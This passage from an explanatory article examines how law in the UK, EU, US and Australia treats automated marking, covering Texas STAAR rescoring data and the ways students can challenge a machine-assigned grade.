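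The bigger change is that UK law has moved from restricting automated decisions in advance towards letting people object afterwards. In the EU, an institution needs one of the three exceptions to let a machine decide alone. In the UK, it can generally do so if it has a lawful reason to use the data and provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

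Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or religion. Institutions can make significant automated decisions with such data only in narrow circumstances, for instance with explicit consent. A university may not expect ordinary coursework to contain sensitive data. But if a nursing student wrote a reflective essay about having depression, software that marked it would be processing information about the student's health.

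### The United States and Australia

The United States has no national equivalent of Ofqual's rule. Texas and Massachusetts rely mainly on automated engines to score written answers in state tests, which an English exam board could not do for GCSEs.

Some states have laws about who decides a grade in class. Under California's Education Code, a pupil's course grade is the one "determined by the teacher of the course", and it is final unless there has been a mistake, fraud, bad faith or incompetence. Legislators wrote this to protect teachers from pressure to change grades, and it does not specify whether a teacher who adopts a machine's mark has "determined" the grade. A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person, but does not require that person to mark every piece of work.

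Ohio required every school district to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026, but the legislature did not require them to leave grading to people.

Most other American material is advice. The federal Department of Education's 2023 report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* recommended keeping people "in the loop", and in 2025 the department said that educators should lead any use of AI paid for with federal grants. Under Washington state's school guidance, people should begin with their own inquiry, then use AI, and finish with their own judgement. A student couldn't use the guidance to have a grade cancelled.

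Before the 2018 round of NAPLAN, Australia's national tests, the country's education ministers decided against automated essay marking. In 2023 they approved the *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* for everyday schoolwork. Under the framework, teachers and school leaders keep control of decisions and remain accountable for those that AI supports. People affected should also be able to question the AI's outputs and any decisions based on them. The framework is national guidance and does not cover universities.

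From 10 December 2026, Australia's federal Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people. This includes programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so an institution can't avoid the duty by having someone click "accept". But the Act does not cover most state schools and public universities, and the disclosure requirement does not give students a right to a human marker.

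A university can discipline a lecturer who ignores its policies, and a student may be able to cite them in a complaint, even though they aren't legislation. The University of Pennsylvania's policy makes grading an obligation, so staff there would find it hard to defend leaving the decision to software. The London School of Economics, however, has permitted AI-assisted marking in a pilot. Two lecturers could therefore do the same thing and be treated very differently by their employers, even if neither had broken a law.

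### Ten seconds

The result for our lecturer varies considerably between legal systems. The first row of the table covers a schoolteacher instead, because the English coursework rule applies to schoolteachers.

| Setting | Would ten seconds be enough? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|
| A level coursework, under JCQ's rules | No, because the teacher has not reviewed all the work | The teacher has broken the marking rules |
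| EU university, under the GDPR | Probably not, if the fail is a significant decision | The university needs an exception and must provide safeguards |
| UK university, under the 2025 Act | Probably not, for the same reason | The university may use the mark if it provides safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data |
| EU university, under the AI Act from December 2027 | Unclear, because the duty concerns oversight of the system | It depends on the instructions, training and time the university gave the lecturer |
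| American university | Usually yes, as far as legislation goes | University policy may still forbid it |
| Australian university | Yes, under the privacy rules | Some universities must disclose the software in a privacy policy |

Forty words out of 2,500 are not "all the relevant data" in any ordinary sense, although the university could present the lecturer's check as human involvement because the lecturer had the authority to change the mark and the competence to judge the essay. Reviewers need to look at enough of the work to form their own view. Legislators have good reason not to set a minimum time for this, since ten seconds might be plenty for a one-word biology answer.

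The university's records could help settle this. If the lecturer accepted all of the model's last 300 marks, the student could compare the lecturer to the German bank, which nearly always followed the score. The university might answer that a careful marker would also accept nearly every mark from a very accurate model. Planting some wrong marks and checking whether the lecturer catches them would test that reply better than counting acceptances.

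Under the AI Act, the university's conduct would matter as well as the lecturer's. If the provider's instructions were to read every essay that the model failed, and the university allowed enough time for this, spending ten seconds on an essay would be the lecturer's lapse in a reasonable system. But if the university expected 300 essays a day, its claim to have arranged proper oversight would be weak, however well it had trained its staff.

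Dyson reports that Bauckham wants clearer limits and said in July that Britain must "legislate and regulate" to settle what AI may and may not do. JCQ's instruction to read all the work and decide the mark regardless of the AI is the clearest rule here, but a school would struggle to enforce it. Software can record how long an essay was open, but not whether the teacher was reading it.

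## How can a student challenge an automated mark?

Suppose the student whose essay got 38 finds out that the lecturer spent ten seconds on it. The student could complain that the essay deserved a higher mark, that nobody qualified had judged it, or that the model marks badly in general. Each complaint needs different evidence and must go to someone with the power to resolve it.

| Complaint | What the student has to show | Who can act on it | What the student might get |
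|---|---|---|---|
| The mark is wrong | The work earns more under the mark scheme | Another qualified marker | A new mark |
| The process was unfair | The institution broke its own rules, or no competent person judged the work | An appeal panel, then an outside adjudicator or a court | A fresh decision, which may be the same mark |
| The system is faulty | Many students' marks are wrong in the same way | The exam board, a regulator or, occasionally, a court | A correction for everyone affected |

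### Rescoring in Texas

Texas has the most experience with large numbers of schools asking for human rescoring of a computer-scored test. Its state tests, known as STAAR, relied more on multiple choice until 2022–23, when state law began limiting such questions to 75% of the points. In 2024 students wrote about 15.8 million answers, and the state had 21 days to score them, according to the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Texas Education Agency began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023, which cut the number of temporary human scorers it needed from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000.

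The engine is trained on answers that people have scored. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency collected 3,000 responses and put them through two rounds of human scoring. The responses came from trials of new questions, which don't count towards students' results. The agency then tests the engine on answers it has not processed before. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine's scores must match human scorers' as often as theirs match one another's, and must have a similar distribution.

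During the real tests, the engine scores every answer written in English, and the agency sends at least 25% of them to people as well. It sends some to check the engine and others because the engine has low confidence in its score, often because the answer is on the border between two scores or is unusual, such as one that is very short or copies most of its words from the reading passage. A person's score always replaces the engine's. People score all the answers in Spanish.

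A parent or school district that doubts a score can have a person rescore the answer, but only the district can submit the request. The score can go up but not down. If it stays the same, the district pays $50.

Texas districts made 2,758 rescoring requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about one for every five requests. Computers had given 58% of the original scores and people 42%.

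The agency's main defence is cost. It estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, or roughly a dollar for each written answer, and delay the results. Officials also stress that few scores change. In 2026, rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of the written answers on the reading tests. But this is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody asked for a rescore of most of the others.

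### Did the computer make more mistakes?

The scores that the state later raised don't show whether the computer or the human scorers were more to blame, because the agency doesn't assign answers to them at random. The computer gave most of the raised scores, but it also gave most of the scores overall. People gave 42% of the raised scores, though they may have given only about a quarter of all scores.

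In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, 800 are straightforward and 200 are difficult. The engine and the human scorers each get 2% of straightforward answers and 20% of difficult ones wrong. The state sends people all the difficult answers and 50 of the straightforward ones. The engine would make about 15 mistakes on the 750 answers it scores. People would make about 41 on their 250, nearly three-quarters of all the mistakes, although they are as accurate as the engine on each type of answer.

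Districts also choose which tests to submit. They have no reason to pay to recheck a score that seems too high, and they may be more suspicious of scores they think came from a computer. To compare error rates, we would need to know at least how many of the 64,489 requests were for each kind of score, which Menchaca's figures don't include.

Because rescoring can't lower a score, some scores will rise by chance. Suppose two competent scorers agree on 70% of essays, and the second is equally likely to score higher or lower on the rest. Rescoring every essay would raise 15% of the scores even if neither scorer had made a clear mistake. Districts pick out the scores that look too low, so they should expect more than 15% of those to rise. The appeals court also said that rescoring can show that the engine and a person disagreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

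Chance is unlikely to explain the youngest pupils' results in 2025, however. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests, taken by children aged about eight or nine, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted, compared with 28% of submitted tests in all grades. Stephanie Elizalde, the head of the Dallas district, asked what had happened in third grade. Dallas may have chosen its third-grade tests more carefully than others, but a difference this large called for an investigation of how the state had scored that grade.

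A successful rescore can matter a great deal to the student. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of the 59 tests the district submitted got higher scores, and seven students went from failing English to passing. One could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team, and another had room for an extra advanced course. But the results arrived weeks after the school year ended, and until then students who should have passed believed they had failed.

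### Why an outsider won't re-mark a university essay

Our university student can't ask the state to rescore the essay, but in England and Wales, a student who is unhappy with the university's final answer can usually complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). However, the Higher Education Act 2004, which set up the scheme, bars complaints about "matters of academic judgment". The Act doesn't define the phrase, but the OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines it as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Marks and degree classes will normally count as academic judgment.

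A judgement does not count as academic judgement just because an academic made it. The OIA can examine whether the university followed its procedures fairly, what the facts were, whether there was evidence of bias, and whether an academic gave an opinion on something outside their field. For example, no expert opinion is needed to see that the university added up the marks wrongly.

The courts take a similar approach. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal compared the question of what mark a student deserves to religious and aesthetic questions, which judges also decline to decide. A judge has no special ability to tell a good chemistry dissertation from a bad one, and the adjudicator's staff could not be experts in every subject either. If judges or staff re-marked work, they would replace an expert's opinion with a less expert one.

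The rule has critics. Perlen, in *A Doctrinal Analysis of the Academic Judgment Immunity within Higher Education*, calls it the only legal immunity for university decisions in England and notes that it has no single legal definition or test. Dickinson (2025), in *Academic judgement?*, points out that other professions have lost similar protection. Barristers can now face negligence claims, and a doctor who relies on the opinion of other doctors must show that the opinion has a logical basis. In a comment on the article, David Palfreyman, who has written about the rule, recalled an English case in which the judge was bemused that several markers had given the same criminal law exam everything from a fail to a first.

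Students with a legal complaint must also be careful about whether they go to the OIA or a court first. Landmark Chambers' *Recent issues in OIA complaints and claims* (2019) warns that once the OIA has dealt with a complaint, it will probably be too late to seek judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a decision was lawful. In a 2017 case against the University of Manchester, three students started court claims and immediately asked for them to be paused while they complained to the OIA. The judge saw no need for students to do this routinely. Going to court first is also risky, because the OIA won't consider a matter that a court has already decided.

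### When no expert has judged the essay

Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) argues that universities that use AI to mark could weaken their own protection, because it depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. A student who can't dispute an expert's view can still dispute whether an expert formed one, since who or what decided the mark is a question of fact that the OIA can investigate.

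The argument suits our student, who can complain that the lecturer could not have judged 2,500 words in ten seconds. The OIA would then only have to find out what the lecturer did. A complaint that the essay deserved 45 would fail because the OIA would have to mark the essay to decide it.

The university could reply that the OIA's definition refers to the kind of question being decided, and that the quality of an essay is a matter for experts whoever or whatever marked it. But if an expert's opinion was essential, the university should have obtained one. A better reply might be that other experts had judged the essay even if the lecturer hadn't. The university could say this if a second academic had read the essay, or if an external examiner had reviewed a sample that included it. An exam board that simply approved a list of marks would be much less help.

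Dickinson doesn't cite a decision that settles the point. The OIA has said that it reviews few complaints involving AI, and almost all of them are about students accused of misusing it.

One complaint about staff shows how hard it can be to prove that a marker used AI. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an MBA student who complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and said that a detection tool had found the feedback to be partly AI-generated. The student wanted the university to reconsider the work and provide fuller feedback. The university denied using AI. It said that markers used a standard template, and that the flagged passages had the same tone as the rest.

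The OIA rejected the complaint. It thought the university had been reasonable to trust the marker's account over the detection tool, since such tools can be unreliable. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner's report had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The OIA treated the complaint about the quality of the feedback as a challenge to academic judgement, which it couldn't consider.

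A student at a university that openly uses AI would not have to prove that software had produced a mark. The dispute would be about what the lecturer did next, and the student could try to obtain the university's records of that using data protection rights.

Students can also point to what the university promised them. According to Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*, the University of Leicester argues that an implicit contract guarantees students assessment by "trained, human experts". If a lecturer there left the marking to a chatbot, a student could complain that the university broke this promise without showing that the mark was wrong. Dickinson also suggests that rushed marking might breach consumer law, which requires universities to provide services with reasonable skill and care. That argument would also apply to a lecturer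 who skimmed the essay without using any software.

The OIA is unlikely to give a student a new mark, even if it upholds their complaint about the marking process. The natural remedy is for the university to have an academic mark the essay properly. That academic might also give it 38, but the student would then at least have a mark that someone could defend.

### Professional judgement in American courts

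American judges are just as reluctant to grade students. In the leading case, the US Supreme Court's *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the university had dismissed a medical student in her final year because of poor clinical work. As a kind of appeal, it had arranged for seven practising doctors to assess Horowitz. Two recommended letting her graduate on time, two dismissing her immediately, and three keeping her on probation.

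Horowitz argued that the university had violated her constitutional right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the state takes away something important. The Court held that the university had done more than enough by warning her about her performance and deciding carefully, and that an academic dismissal didn't require a formal hearing. It compared the decision to a professor's choice of grade, which also requires expert evaluation of a lot of information. It said courts are "particularly ill-equipped to evaluate academic performance".

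In 1985 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Scott Ewing, whom the University of Michigan had dismissed after he failed an important written exam. Ewing wanted to retake it. The Court again deferred to the faculty but left a narrow exception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Curbs Second-Guessing of Faculty Rulings*, judges may overturn an academic decision if it departs so far from accepted academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

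An American student whose lecturer accepted a machine's mark after ten seconds could try to use this exception, at least against a public university, which must respect constitutional rights. The argument resembles Dickinson's, since the student says there was no judgement for the courts to defer to. But Ewing's case set a demanding test, and both cases were about dismissal from medical school. A court might find that one low grade didn't involve a constitutional right.

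The reference to accepted norms could also work against students. At present, a lecturer who approves a fail without reading the essay clearly departs from what academics are expected to do. If most lecturers did this, a university could argue that it had become the norm.

### Secret scores in Houston

Teachers fared much better in an American ruling about a secret system that scored them. From 2011 the Houston school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results, compared with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The company treated its program as a trade secret, so neither the district nor the teachers could check the scores.

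The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court allowed one of its claims to go ahead. The teachers' expert had seen far more of the computer code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores. The judge concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way" to ensure that their scores were correct, and could lose their jobs by mistake. The company could keep its secrets, but if the district couldn't use secret scores fairly, it would have to stop using them to decide who loses a job.

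The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a drug test. The laboratory had described its methods to them, but their urine samples had been destroyed, so they couldn't have anyone repeat the test. An appeals court ruled that this was unfair. By the same reasoning, a general description of Houston's scoring system wasn't enough for the teachers.

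The judge rejected the union's other claims, including that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational. The Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", so a student who could show only that an automated grader was rather inaccurate would probably lose this kind of claim. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the AFT, a national teachers' union. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers' unions had filed more than a dozen such lawsuits around the country at about the same time.

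The ruling is a useful analogy for students, but not a precedent that protects them. The teachers' contracts gave them a legal interest in their jobs, and a student has no such contract for a grade. An automated grade is also easier to check. A teacher's score depended on the results of students across Texas, so nobody could check it by looking at the teacher's own work, whereas another examiner can mark a student's essay again.

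The ruling therefore fits grade-setting formulas better. Houston told teachers it couldn't recalculate one person's score, because it would have to pay to run the whole analysis again and everyone else's score might change. Students in England had a similar problem in 2020, when their grades depended on their school's past results and there was no script to re-mark.

### Who gets to appeal?

In Texas, a student's chance of a rescore depends heavily on the district. More than 250 of about 1,200 districts and charter school networks submitted requests in 2026. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% of them got higher scores. The North East district in San Antonio submitted none because it looked at some students' scores and decided that rescoring wouldn't improve them or its schools' ratings.

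Those ratings give districts their own reason to request rescoring. Texas grades its schools from A to F, partly on their test results, and the state can replace a district's elected board if a school does badly for several years. The Dallas district estimated that rescoring had helped five of its schools get better ratings. Another San Antonio district, Northside, told KSAT that it had used "internal modeling" to decide which schools' tests to submit, and sent 60 tests from one school. This is a sensible way to spend public money, but it meant that a student with an equally doubtful score at another school did not get a rescore.

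Parents can ask the district to request a rescore, but the fee may discourage them. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson, thought the school's mostly low-income parents were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. He was grateful that the district took the risk for them. If the state charged $50 for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts would have owed it about $2.5 million in total.

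The state now automatically rescores the essays of students who are one point short of the next performance level, whether or not their parents know how to ask. This began in December 2025, although the law doesn't require it until the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Some districts said that this freed money for other requests, and one used it to submit students who were two points short. A student whose essay deserved five more points still needs somebody to notice the error and request a rescore.

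Students in England also depend on their schools, since exam boards don't accept review requests directly from students, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Qualifications Wales' *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools and colleges in Wales challenged 1.4% of the GCSE grades issued in summer 2025. That share is small given how often examiners disagree, so many students with doubtful grades probably never challenge them.

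Automated marking could make these reviews harder to run. Ofqual's Sir Ian Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He added that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker, according to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). If students trusted the software less than they trust examiners, boards might also face far more appeals, as happened in Texas.

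### Can appeals repair a fault that affects everyone?

Suppose a scoring engine takes a point off 5,000 students' essays because they use short, plain sentences. If 200 of the students appeal and win, the other 4,800 still have the wrong score. The appeals also create a new unfairness. Two students who wrote equally good essays can now have different scores, perhaps only because one student's school was less active in pursuing appeals.

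To get everyone's score corrected, someone has to show that the scoring system is at fault, which is much harder than showing that one essay deserves another point. In 2024, five Texas school districts, later joined by 28 more, asked a court to stop the state from publishing school ratings, partly because they believed the scoring engine was unreliable. A trial judge agreed to block the ratings, but in July 2025 the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals overturned the decision and dismissed the case.

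The districts' witnesses, all experienced school administrators, described surprising results, such as a fall of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science. The state's experts replied that these children had been in first grade when the pandemic closed their schools. The court held that only an expert in testing could show that the engine was unreliable, and the districts hadn't called one. It added that with more than 100 million test answers a year, some strange patterns were bound to appear by chance.

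This was a reasonable criticism of the districts' evidence, but the court did not establish that the engine was accurate. It decided that the districts had no evidence that the state's education commissioner had broken the law, which doesn't specify whether people or machines should score the tests. The districts had also asked for data on rescoring requests and essay scores. A dissenting judge would have allowed them some of it, but the majority thought the request was far too broad. People outside the testing agency can therefore be stuck, because they need its data to prove a fault, but a court may want better evidence of a fault before ordering the agency to release the data.

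The agency can act without waiting for that kind of proof. In September 2026 Texas gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*. The correction concerned questions that students answer with a number, a word or a short phrase, which the scoring engine doesn't score, and it was unrelated to the 64,489 requests. In a routine annual review, experts looked for answers that the original rules had wrongly rejected. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" when the right answer was "first". Everyone who had given one of the newly accepted answers got the credit without having to appeal or pay a fee.

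Appeals can also help an agency find faults in its scoring engine if it studies them together. The Texas agency could compare successful requests by grade, question and original scorer, and investigate any group that stood out, as the third-grade results did in 2025. In 2026 another district near San Antonio, Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, reported that scores changed on 29% of the reading tests it had submitted from grades 3 to 8, but only 8% of those from high school English. These percentages come from a small number of tests in one district, but the state has the same information for every district.

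In 2025, after one teacher noticed something odd, Massachusetts and its testing company looked for other essays with the same problem, and the state corrected about 1,400 scores. Such searches are easier for some faults than for others. A computer can find every essay containing "ferst" in a few seconds. But if an appeal showed that an engine had scored an essay wrongly because it opened with the opposing view, the agency would have no simple way to find similar essays. People would have to read a sample of low-scoring essays to find out how common the mistake was, and if it was common, they might have to rescore them all.
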